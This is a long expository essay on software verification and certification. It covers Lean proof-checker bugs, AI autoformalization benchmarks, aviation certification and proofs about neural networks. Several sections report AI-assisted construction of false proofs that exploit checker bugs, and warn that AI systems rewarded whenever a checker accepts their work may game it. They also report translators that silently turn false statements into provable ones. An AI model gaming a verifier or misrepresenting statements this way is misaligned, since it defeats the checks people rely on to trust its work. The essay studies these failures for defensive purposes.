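The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and lets the program read far more into them. This was the same kind of overflow as in binary search, but it was in the trusted base. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

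The clean result for the Lean code does not show how much the proofs contributed, because the tools mainly tested for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's type system prevents many of these even in programs without theorems. Claude gave the type system the credit in its own assessment of the code. Measuring what the proofs added would require checking for wrong output and comparing lean-zip with an unproved Lean program.

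In the DARPA trial that Brookings describes, expert hackers failed to take over a helicopter's flight controls. The trial was part of a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). The central verified component was the seL4 kernel, which kept the programs on the computer apart, so attackers who controlled one program, such as the camera software, could not use it to reach the flight controls. Much of the other software on board had not been proved correct.

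A fairly small proof can therefore protect a system against defects in much larger unproved programs, but those programs can still fail. If the camera software crashes, the helicopter loses its camera. A defect in the flight-control program itself could still crash the helicopter without any attacker, and keeping programs apart would not prevent it.

### False proofs that Lean accepted

In July 2026 the proof assistant Lean accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1.

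Ramana Kumar had produced the disproof with help from AI, and it exploited a bug in Lean's proof-checking kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that can never be true. Every statement follows from False, so a kernel that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept a proof of anything, including that a faulty program is correct.

In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a discussion forum post, skybrian quotes the developers' explanation of the bug. For certain unusual definitions, the kernel built an auxiliary definition that left out some of the original's parts, and it never checked the omitted parts. Someone writing an ordinary proof would not run into this, because another part of Lean checks those parts before the definition reaches the kernel. The disproof bypassed that check by sending the definition directly to the kernel.

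Users who do not want to rely on one kernel can recheck a proof with nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately in another programming language. But a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the disproof. It checked the parts that the official kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug kept it from verifying a name in one kind of expression. The disproof had an expression of that kind in the place that the official kernel skipped. Each checker would have rejected the expression if it had not had its own bug.

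Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after Gopinathan reported the bug on 28 July, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a corrected release dated the same day. The nanoda bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported, was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so anyone using the newest version of nanoda would have caught the false proof.

A second checker adds less assurance if its developers copied code from the first. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's official kernel because its developers had carried over the way the kernel handles the definitions involved.

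An honest mistake is very unlikely to get past two independent checkers, because it would have to trigger a bug in each, but a dishonest author can look for one bug in each checker and build a proof that uses both. AI makes this search easier. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because AI models had become good enough to find them. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that his model had seen the report about nanoda. The risk of such cheating is greatest with proofs from AI systems that are rewarded whenever the checker accepts their work.

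Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit that bug only from a program running in the same process as the kernel. It did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking suspicious proofs, although the Collatz bug did get past that tool.

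Later in the year the security company Trail of Bits produced a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without any bug in the kernel. According to *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the problem was a function that extracts part of a string. For one byte at an impossibly large position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code gave the whole original string. Lean has an option to settle a statement by running compiled code, which let Trail of Bits prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and then anything else. Lean's developers fixed a related memory problem in about three hours and the mismatch itself in five days.

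A careful reader could have had Lean list this theorem's assumptions and noticed an extra one about compiled code. Accepting that assumption means trusting Lean's whole compiler as well as its small kernel.

Rocq, which checked the proofs about the 239 library entry points, has had such bugs too, and its developers keep a public list of the serious ones. But the Lean cases all involved people who were trying to fool the checker, and none of the accounts mentions a proof written in good faith that turned out to be wrong because of these bugs.

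### How a false claim becomes provable

People increasingly use AI systems to translate ordinary language into formal statements. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether these systems preserve a statement's meaning when it is wrong. They took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical arguments, had a language model add an error to each, and asked eight AI systems to translate both versions into Lean. Another AI system then tried to prove or refute each translation.

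If a false step turns into a provable statement, the translator must have changed its meaning, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction. One of their examples began as:

*3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 45.*

This is right, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. In the altered version, 45 became 51. A faithful translation would be:

*For every real number x, if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51.*

This is false, because 3ˣ = 5 when *x* is about 1.465, and 3ˣ⁺² is then 45. A system called Kimina instead wrote:

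*For every natural number x, if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51.*

If *x* is a natural number, 3ˣ can be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, but never 5, so no *x* meets the statement's condition. A counterexample would have to meet the condition but not the conclusion, so none exists and the statement is true. It would also be true with 52 or a million in place of 51. Lean would be right to accept a proof of the original statement. Kimina had used real numbers in the correct version of the step.

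If no input satisfies a specification's precondition, every program meets that specification, so it is worth checking that at least one realistic input satisfies the precondition.

All four systems trained specially for translation silently corrected many errors. Goedel was the best of them at translating correct steps, but it also made the most silent corrections on the three harder problem sets. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made silent corrections less often. Cornish and colleagues think the specialised systems learned to do this because their training favoured statements that Lean could prove.

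The test misses many other mistakes. A system that translated every correct step as "0 = 0" and every wrong one as "0 = 1" would get a perfect score. The test also depends on the errors making the steps false. A panel of language models judged that they did in 97.8 percent of cases, and human annotators mostly agreed.

*LeanSide* (2026), a study of a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, found a similar pattern. Human experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2 percent) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19 percent). In 12 cases, the system had corrected a small mistake by the student, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix.

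### Specifications and models of real programs

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to write specifications of 581 programming contest problems for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. They found a way to run each specification on examples, including inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed all the tests for 77.8 percent of the problems. Other leading models did so for 51.1 to 57.8 percent, and open-source models for 21.5 to 25.5 percent. The models often failed on problems for which they could write a correct program.

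Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the possible mistakes with a version of binary search that must return the first position of the key:

| Mistake in the specification | Example that exposes it | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition requires each entry to be larger than the one before. | The valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | The proof does not cover lists with repeated entries. |
| The precondition does not require the list to be in order. | The invalid list 3, 2, 3 | A correct program can fail to verify. |
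| The postcondition does not allow the answer −1. | A search for 24 in the first list | A correct program fails to verify. |
| The postcondition allows any position that holds the key. | The answer 3 in a search for 20, which first appears at position 1 | A program that returns the wrong position can verify. |

The engineer will probably notice the second and third mistakes because the proof fails. The first and last are more dangerous because the proof can succeed. For instance, Bloch's repaired binary search returns position 2 when it looks for 20 in the first list. That was correct for his purposes but is wrong for this task, and the last specification would accept it.

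Catching such mistakes requires testing preconditions and postconditions together. A specification could reject a wrong answer only because it rejects the input, even if that input is valid. *VerusEval* (2026) therefore counts a wrong answer as rejected only if the specification accepts the input and rejects the output.

Asking another language model to review the specification is a weaker check than testing it. Agarwal and colleagues found that a model acting as judge missed 26 percent of the failures that the tests exposed. The tests miss some failures too. The success rate fell steadily as the researchers added more tests, so the true share of Gemini's specifications that are correct may be below 77.8 percent.

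A formal model of existing code can misrepresent that code even if its syntax is correct. *SysMoBench* (2025) is a benchmark in which AI systems read the code of real systems and write models of them in TLA+, the notation Amazon used for its designs. Tolmach and Klaus report that the leading AI systems scored nearly 100 percent for syntax but only about 46 percent for conformance, which measures whether the TLA+ model behaves like the code.

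When the benchmark's developers asked Claude for a model of the data store Etcd, it essentially reproduced a model from the appendix of the research paper on Raft, the protocol Etcd uses. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In a model of another system, ZooKeeper, a machine's old votes stayed on record after it voted again, whereas the real code overwrites them. One could prove a theorem about either model and learn little about the system it was meant to describe.

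These benchmarks measure first attempts by AI systems that no expert has reviewed. They do not measure how often the specifications of finished systems such as seL4 are wrong. The models also change quickly. Cornish and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, but by September 2026 Boris Cherny was using Opus 5.5 to formalise code.

### Which defects cause malfunctions

Defects in unproved code are the most likely to cause malfunctions. Fonseca and colleagues found that all 11 bugs in the unproved shim layer made a server crash, hang, lose data or give wrong results, while none of the five bugs in specifications and tools did. Ordinary testing also exposes bugs in unproved code well because they cause visible failures. The researchers built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs, and most of these tests target the few hundred lines where proved and unproved code meet.

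Because a bug in a proof checker does not change how a program runs, it does harm only if the program has a defect that the checker should have exposed. This combination is unlikely when the developer is honest, and rechecking the proof with an independent tool makes it even less likely.

Defects in specifications are the hardest to find, because the proof succeeds and the checker correctly accepts it. IronFleet, for example, contained code to make sure that a repeated request took effect only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this code by changing seven lines, and the system still passed verification. They then proved that the specification allowed a single request to raise a counter to any value. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and that their definition of correctness did not include it.

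The audits give fairly good evidence that defects are rare inside the proved part. Yang and colleagues explained the cause of eight CompCert bugs, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, and the lean-zip test exposed two. Only three of these 26 arose in proved code: the two PowerPC bugs and Verdi's stack overflow. In each case the formal model left out a physical limit of the machine, as Bentley's proof of binary search did. Engineers can guard against such omissions by listing the machine's limits and testing programs close to them.

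None of this shows how often verified software fails in use. By the formula for tests without a failure, 105.8 million runs of lean-zip without a memory error in the Lean code would mean, at 95 percent confidence, that such errors occur less than once in 35 million runs. But that bound would apply only to files like those the fuzzers generated. Most people open ordinary files, which are much less likely to cause errors, while an attacker who finds one bad file can send it repeatedly. Similarly, Verdi's stack overflow might never happen in a small office but could happen regularly in a busy data centre where machines are often offline for hours.

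## Certified software in service

Airliners and metro trains have run certified software for decades, so their records give some idea of how often such software fails in use. The records need careful reading, because regulators often certify software that nobody has proved correct. Civil aviation rules describe in detail what regulators accept instead of proof.

### Levels and objectives

An aircraft maker first works out how each function, such as the autopilot or the fuel system, could fail and how bad the result would be. The worst result determines the software's level, which determines how much evidence the developer must produce. An industry standard, DO-178, lists this evidence. DO-178B appeared in 1992 and its successor, DO-178C, in December 2011.

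In the table, the number of objectives at each level of DO-178B comes from *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011), and the limits on each class of failure come from *AC 25.1309-1B*, a guidance document from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit on that failure, per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
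| A | Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³, with no calculation required | 28 |
| E | None | None | None |

Most objectives concern the link between what the software should do and what it does. For example, the developer must connect every requirement to particular lines of code and tests. People outside the development team must do some of the checks.

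The objective that Level A adds to Level B is a test criterion known as modified condition/decision coverage. For each condition in a decision, testers must show that changing that condition alone changes the outcome. The screening program decides whether to print a letter by checking three conditions, and four tests are enough to cover them:

| Age | Months since last letter | Letter? |
|---|---|---|
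| 60 | 40 | Yes |
| 45 | 40 | No |
| 80 | 40 | No |
| 60 | 12 | No |

The faulty program, in which the programmer typed "below 70", passes all four tests. DO-178 also calls for testing values at the limits, and a test with a woman of exactly 70 would expose the mistake if the written requirement has the right limit.

Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, objected that this criterion is extremely expensive and that studies had yet to confirm its benefits. Rushby sees more value in it because testers can meet it only if the requirements are very detailed. They must derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. Measuring coverage this way also reveals code that no requirement calls for.

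The FAA cannot check all this evidence itself, so it relies heavily on manufacturers' employees whom it has approved as reviewing engineers. They know the system better than an outsider would, but their independence is a concern.

### When a proof may replace a test

Aircraft makers must comply with airworthiness regulations, but they can choose how to show that their software complies. According to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), DO-178C is an acceptable way but not the only one. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), the European regulator, EASA, also accepts DO-178C and allows alternatives that ensure equivalent software safety.

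DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, permits formal analysis to replace some tests. It applies only if a developer chooses formal methods, and it must be used together with DO-178C. Airliner software can therefore be certified at the highest level without any formal proof.

Before DO-333, developers who wanted credit for a proof had to justify it as an alternative method, as *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* explains. The supplement removes that step but sets conditions. The analysis must be sound, and the formal model must not leave out anything the real software could do. Test coverage also makes no sense for a proof, so Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe four checks that take its place:

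- The developer has proved every requirement in question and can justify every assumption behind the proofs, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- The requirements specify an output for every possible input.
- No output depends on an input that the design does not connect to it.
- A reviewer has looked for code that does not correspond to any requirement.

The second check can reveal a gap between two requirements, for instance if neither covers a speed of exactly zero. But formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement, as Moy and Ledinot acknowledge.

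Since 2001, Airbus has moved formal verification from research into its development teams. An engineer writes a precondition and a postcondition for each function in the C code, and a proof tool checks the function against them. These proofs replaced some tests of individual functions on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. Airbus still tests the assembled program on its hardware and examines the compiler's output, because the proofs cover only the C code. Even with this extra work, the company reports less effort overall, mainly because the proofs are easy to repeat after each change.

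Dassault tried something similar on flight-control software for its Falcon business jets, in units of about 50,000 lines. It wanted to show that several hundred internal conditions would hold even with abnormal inputs. Abstract interpretation proved about 85 percent of them, and deductive verification proved the rest. Engineers had argued for these conditions by hand and had never tested them, so Dassault could not calculate a saving over testing. Both accounts come from one article, and four of its five authors worked for the two manufacturers or for suppliers of verification tools.

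### Why software has a level and no failure rate

The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours applies to an event, such as the loss of all pitch control, rather than to a program. The FAA distinguishes a failure, which stops a part from working as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in a requirement or the code. An error can cause a failure but does not count as one. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will wear out and combine that rate with the rates for other parts. They have no comparable rate for a mistake that is either in the program or not, and testing cannot establish one as low as one in a billion hours.

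For complex systems the FAA therefore accepts "development assurance", planned work meant to find and correct errors. The work must be more rigorous where errors could have worse effects. *The Use of Formal Methods* points out that this arrangement is weak because nobody has reliably shown that a given development method causes a given level of quality.

Rushby was puzzled that the limits are failure rates while the extra objectives at the higher levels all concern correctness. He resolved this with the probability of perfection, which rises as evidence grows that the program is correct.

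He also tried to estimate what Level A achieves in practice. Software had contributed to several incidents in aircraft that had flown far less than a billion hours, so he thought the overall failure rate could be around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Aircraft software also goes through an enormous amount of testing in the assembled aircraft. He supposed that this keeps the failure probability of an imperfect program below about 10⁻³. Since

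*10⁻⁷ = 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴,*

A program certified to Level A might still have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect. This is a rough guess, but it helps correct the mistake of treating 10⁻⁹ as a measured property of certified software.

### The record in the air

In 2011, Rushby wrote that nobody had attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error, although one accident had caused serious injuries. Two years later, Moy and Ledinot made the narrower claim that no deaths since 1992 had been attributed to faulty *implementation* of software requirements.

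The difference matters for accidents like the one at Warsaw in 1993. To stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, the software on an Airbus A320 allowed reverse thrust only when it received pulses from turning wheels. The aircraft slid on a film of water when it landed, so the wheels did not turn, the software blocked reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Two people died. In Jackson's simplified account, the code met its requirement. The requirement should have depended on whether the aircraft was on the ground, but someone had assumed that turning wheels meant the same thing.

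Rushby concluded from the incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. This suggests that replacing more tests with proofs would prevent few accidents in this industry, because testing already seems to catch the defects that a proof of the code would find.

However, the companies do not publish their internal data, so outsiders learn about a defect only when it leads to an incident that somebody investigates. Programming errors that caused no visible trouble are therefore missing from the count.

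### A driverless metro and an air traffic system

Most certified flight software has been tested rather than formally proved correct, so its service record provides little evidence about how well proof works. Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which has run without drivers since October 1998, provides better evidence because its developers wrote the safety-critical software with the B method. They began with an abstract specification and turned it into code in several steps, proving at each step that the more detailed version conformed to the previous one.

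In *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (2007), Lecomte, Servat and Pouzancre report that the developers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B and generated 86,000 lines of Ada code from them. Nobody found a bug in that code after the proofs were complete, either in tests or in service. In 2007 the software was still at version 1.0. The three worked for ClearSy, a company that sells tools and services for the B method.

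Nine years without a known bug is impressive, but it is too short a time to confirm the failure rates that regulators want. Nine years of continuous running is about 79,000 hours. The formula for tests without a failure then gives a rate below one failure in 26,000 hours at 95 percent confidence. If 20 trains had run the whole time, the total would be about 1.6 million train-hours and the bound would be about one failure in 500,000 hours. Even that is far too little operating time to confirm a limit of one failure in a trillion hours, like the one for an urban train processor.

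CDIS, the air traffic information system that Pfleeger and Hatton studied, is a useful comparison because its developers did little formal proof. The British company Praxis delivered the system, which had about 200,000 lines of C, to London's controllers in 1992, so the 1997 study covers at most five years of use. Users and maintainers reported fewer than one fault per thousand lines after delivery, which was good for the time but could still mean nearly 200 faults. Pfleeger and Hatton thought the formal specifications had helped indirectly, by leading to simple and fairly independent components that were easy to test.

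These figures do not show that proof accounts for the difference between nearly 200 faults and none, because the Line 14 figure covers only safety-critical code, while the CDIS figure covers the whole system. The two systems also did different jobs and had different developers.

### Other explanations for the good records

Rushby listed several reasons for aviation's safety record that are unrelated to the text of DO-178. Investigators examine every accident thoroughly, and the industry acts on what they find. Aircraft designs change slowly. Few companies make the software, and most have long experience and take safety seriously. He worried that outsourcing to less experienced suppliers was weakening some of these protections.

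Line 14 had other advantages. Its trains run on a closed track with doors along the platforms, and a train that detects a problem can usually stop, while an aircraft in flight has no equally safe option. A team willing to prove 86,000 lines of code is also likely to be careful in other ways.

To separate these effects, researchers would need failure data on similar systems built with and without proof. Jackson drew a comparison with road safety, where the US government records every fatal car accident, about 40,000 a year when he wrote, so researchers can connect the risk to features of the car. In 2009 no government agency recorded fatal accidents related to software. For medical devices, the US regulator had recorded 30,000 deaths and 600,000 injuries from failures over 20 years, but nobody knew how many involved software, and perhaps only one device failure in 40 was reported.

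The National Academies made the same complaint in 2007 and asked for public collections of detailed accident reports. They also judged that formal methods had been shown to work only for small and medium-sized critical systems. The proofs for seL4 and the 239 library entry points came later, but they cover fairly small programs or limited properties, so they have not clearly overturned that judgement.

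A regulator's approval is, on its own, weak evidence that software is safe. Jackson cites a radiation-therapy machine certified by the US regulator that gave patients in Panama fatal overdoses in 2001, partly because of badly engineered software.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both aircraft had a new flight-control function, MCAS, which pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal part of the tail. It was supposed to act when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. In the first crash, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

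Indonesia's final accident report (2019) found that MCAS met the certification requirements and attributed the fault to the assumptions behind its design. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted activation and correct it. On that assumption, the failure seemed mild enough for MCAS to depend on a single sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an unwanted activation in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

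Under the FAA's rules, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, so the rule did not stop the design. The FAA's current guidance still allows manufacturers to assume that a crew will correct a failure if the signs are recognisable and the workload is not excessive. Manufacturers are supposed to consult pilots and human-factors specialists about that assumption. According to the guidance, it is not yet feasible to calculate the probability that a crew will make a mistake.

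### What a proof of the MAX software would have shown

A simplified version of the requirement for MCAS is:

*If the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the measured angle of attack is above the limit, push the nose down.*

A proof that the code met this requirement would have succeeded. It would have covered every possible sensor reading, including one 21 degrees too high, and the software would still have behaved exactly as it did on both flights.

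Suppose instead that the engineers had tried to prove a statement about the aircraft:

*If the true angle of attack is below the limit, never push the nose down.*

This proof fails because the software receives only the measured angle, and it can succeed only if we also assume that the sensor is accurate. DO-333 requires the developer to justify such assumptions, so someone would have had to explain why it was safe to trust one sensor. Jackson drew the same lesson from Warsaw, that the critical property should describe the physical world and not the signals that reach the software. But an engineer who believed that pilots would cope might still have accepted the assumption.

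An attempt to prove the display software correct would probably have failed and exposed a different mistake. The software was supposed to warn the crew when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Boeing said in 2019 that the software had not met its requirements and that its engineers had discovered the problem in 2017. The Indonesian investigators counted the missing warning among the factors that contributed to the first crash, because a warning could have helped mechanics identify the faulty sensor.

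Formal verification might therefore have removed one contributing factor but not the main ones. Boeing eventually fixed MCAS by changing its requirements, so that it now compares both sensors, stays off if they disagree, and acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too large.

The crashes also show how much a claim about a safety record depends on what counts as a software failure. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) write, citing Rushby (2011), that no commercial crash on record has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. That claim can still be defended if software fails only when it violates its requirements, but it is no longer true under the definition that Avižienis and colleagues use, which judges a system by its purpose.

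### The rules for learned components

DO-178 does not suit neural networks. No requirement corresponds to a particular number in the network, so a developer cannot trace one to the other. Coverage also becomes too easy to achieve. The code does the same arithmetic for every X-ray image, so a few images may be enough to run every instruction in the screening service's network.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has therefore been developing separate guidance. Its 2024 concept paper covers neural networks that assist people or work in a team with them, but excludes networks that keep learning in service. Developers have to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and measure its performance on new data. Formal methods are one way to provide evidence about the network's stability. In November 2025 EASA opened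 a consultation on turning this approach into formal guidance.

EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation, and its American counterpart SAE set up a joint group in 2019 to write ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for machine learning in aircraft. Like DO-178, it is a process standard. It covers how developers specify, train and check a model, and following it would not prove that the model is correct.

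The European Union's AI Act applies to many more industries. Developers of high-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment before selling them, keep detailed technical documentation and provide for human oversight. These duties start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and in August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Levy and Perl point out that the Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk and does not specify what form evidence of accuracy and robustness must take. They also cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who objects that developers largely certify themselves.

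Audits under the 2026 rules for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, also examine processes and involve no proof. An auditor can establish that a company followed its own safety procedures, but this does not establish how its model will behave. DO-178 is also mostly about process, but it requires that process to produce specific evidence about a specific program. Decades of accident investigations have tested whether that evidence is enough, while the audit rules have no such history.

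### Certification by sampling

Levy and Perl propose a statistical certificate as an alternative to proof. An authority chooses the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances, ε, that the system must withstand. The developer then uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to estimate the failure probability. The tools need only the network's outputs, so an outside body can repeat the test without access to the network's internals.

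Their example is a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. RoMA starts with one image in which the network correctly recognises a pedestrian and creates many slightly altered copies, for instance with random noise. For each copy it records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability that a score exceeds a danger threshold *t* is

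*P(failure) = 1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ),*

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above the mean. Suppose that the mean is 0.20, the standard deviation 0.05 and the threshold 0.50. The threshold is then six standard deviations above the mean, and the formula gives a failure probability of about one in a billion.

RoMA can estimate this figure without a billion copies, but the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Among 1,000 copies, probably none would score even four standard deviations above the mean. If the true distribution were a similar bell curve with slightly thicker tails (Student's *t* with ten degrees of freedom), a score at least six standard deviations above the mean would occur about once in 38,000 copies. RoMA first checks whether the scores look normal and tries to transform them if they do not, but a few hundred samples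 would often be too few to reveal such a small difference in the tails.

gRoMA repeats the procedure for *N* images and averages the results. It then adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent quantities between 0 and 1. With confidence 1 − α,

*true average ≤ measured average + √(ln(1/α) / 2N).*

Even if the measured average is zero, 99 percent confidence in a limit of 1 percent requires about 23,000 images. Levy and Perl suggest a limit of 10⁻⁹ for the braking system, borrowed from aviation. That would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, or some 73,000 years at a million images a second. The method therefore has the same problem that Butler and Finelli described for ordinary software, and is practical only for much weaker limits.

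To combine different disturbances, such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, Levy and Perl weight each failure probability by how often the disturbance occurs:

*P(total) ≈ ω₁ × P(failure | ε₁) + ω₂ × P(failure | ε₂) + … ≤ δ.*

If glare affects 5 percent of driving and causes a failure in one image in 1,000, it contributes 1 in 20,000 to the total. The aviation limit is per hour, but the tools estimate a probability per altered image, so the two can't be compared directly. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If each image had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of failure, a failure would occur about once in 28,000 hours. A single bad image might not stop the car from braking, and the calculation would have to account for that.

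The evidence for the tools comes from much easier cases. On networks with 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, RoMA's estimates were within 1 percent of the true values and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent, but it does not test the method on rates near one in a billion. For language models with random typing errors in the input, the scores often failed the test for normality. The estimates were still close, for example 94.44 percent against a true value of 94.61 percent, but Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee no longer holds then. They describe the braking example as a proof of concept and leave a trial on a real system to future work.

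Random sampling can also miss a small region of inputs where the network fails badly, and an attacker will look for such a region. Levy and Perl intend the certificate to measure ordinary reliability under accidental disturbances, so it does not cover attacks. It also becomes invalid if conditions move outside the range the authority chose.

A more serious limitation for the screening service is that gRoMA starts only from images the network already classifies correctly. If the network misses one tumour in ten, the calculation excludes those images, and the network could still receive an excellent certificate for its stability on the rest.

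## Proofs about trained neural networks

Sampling can estimate how often a neural network fails on images near a chosen one, while a proof can show that it never fails on them. Such proofs are possible because a trained network is a fixed calculation. Each layer multiplies its inputs by parameters, which are numbers set in training, then adds up the results and applies a simple function. A verification tool can therefore treat the network like any other program, with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. The networks discussed below perform the same finite number of steps for every input, so Rice's theorem does not rule out checking them automatically, but the check may take too long to finish.

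### Robustness properties

The usual goal is a robustness property, which requires that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Suppose radiologists have put an X-ray image *a* in class *c*, and f_j(x) is the network's score for class *j* on image *x*. The network answers with the class that has the highest score. The property is then:

*For every x: if |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every class j other than c.*

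Here *i* runs over the brightness values in the image, and ε limits how much each may change. Many benchmarks use colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 brightness values on a scale from 0 to 255. If each value can stay the same or go up or down by one, the number of possible images has 1,466 digits, so nobody can test them all.

This property is local, because it concerns the surroundings of one image. A global version can't simply require the same answer for any two similar images, since two nearly identical images may lie on either side of the line between "tumour" and "no tumour". Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, therefore limit how much the scores can change:

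*For all x and x′: if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δ for every i, then |f_j(x) − f_j(x′)| ≤ ε for every j.*

To prove this, a tool has to analyse two copies of the network at once over the whole range of inputs. Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks.

Engineers can also try to prove that an output stays within a given range, or that it never falls when a certain input rises.

### A network with two hidden units

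Most of the networks in this section use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU replaces a negative number with 0 and leaves other numbers alone, so it computes max(0, z). The following network has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 - x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 - x1)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* is at most 1.5. Interval arithmetic tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. This shows only that their sum lies between 0 and 2, which is not enough for the proof.

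The property is nevertheless true. The intervals do not record that h₁ and h₂ can never both be positive, just as they did not record that *low* never exceeds *high* in binary search. The engineer can recover this information by considering two cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

Every input belongs to one of these cases, so *y* is at most 1.

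Many current tools first try to manage without splitting, by using straight lines as bounds. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. This gives

*h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2.*

When we add the two bounds, the inputs cancel and leave *y* ≤ 1. Unlike the intervals, the lines preserve information about how each unit depends on the inputs.

Straight-line bounds can still be too loose. The expression max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5, but the best bound from lines of this kind is 0.75. Splitting on which input is larger lowers the bound to 0.5. The leading tools combine the two methods by computing bounds, splitting the problem where the bounds are too loose, and computing new bounds for each part.

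### Up to 2ⁿ cases

Each ReLU is in one of two states, either outputting 0 or passing its input on. If a tool fixes the state of every unit, the network becomes a weighted sum of its inputs, and standard methods can check the property quickly. But *n* units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

In the small example, checking two of the four combinations was enough, but in some networks every combination can occur. For example, if each of *n* inputs feeds its own unit, max(0, xᵢ − 0.5), then each unit can be on or off regardless of the others. This gives 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Good bounds can let a tool skip most combinations, but this isn't guaranteed for every network.

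Katz and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect proofs about neural networks to be difficult. They showed that deciding whether any input in a given range leads to an output in a given range is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed input by running the network on it, but a method that always found such an input quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

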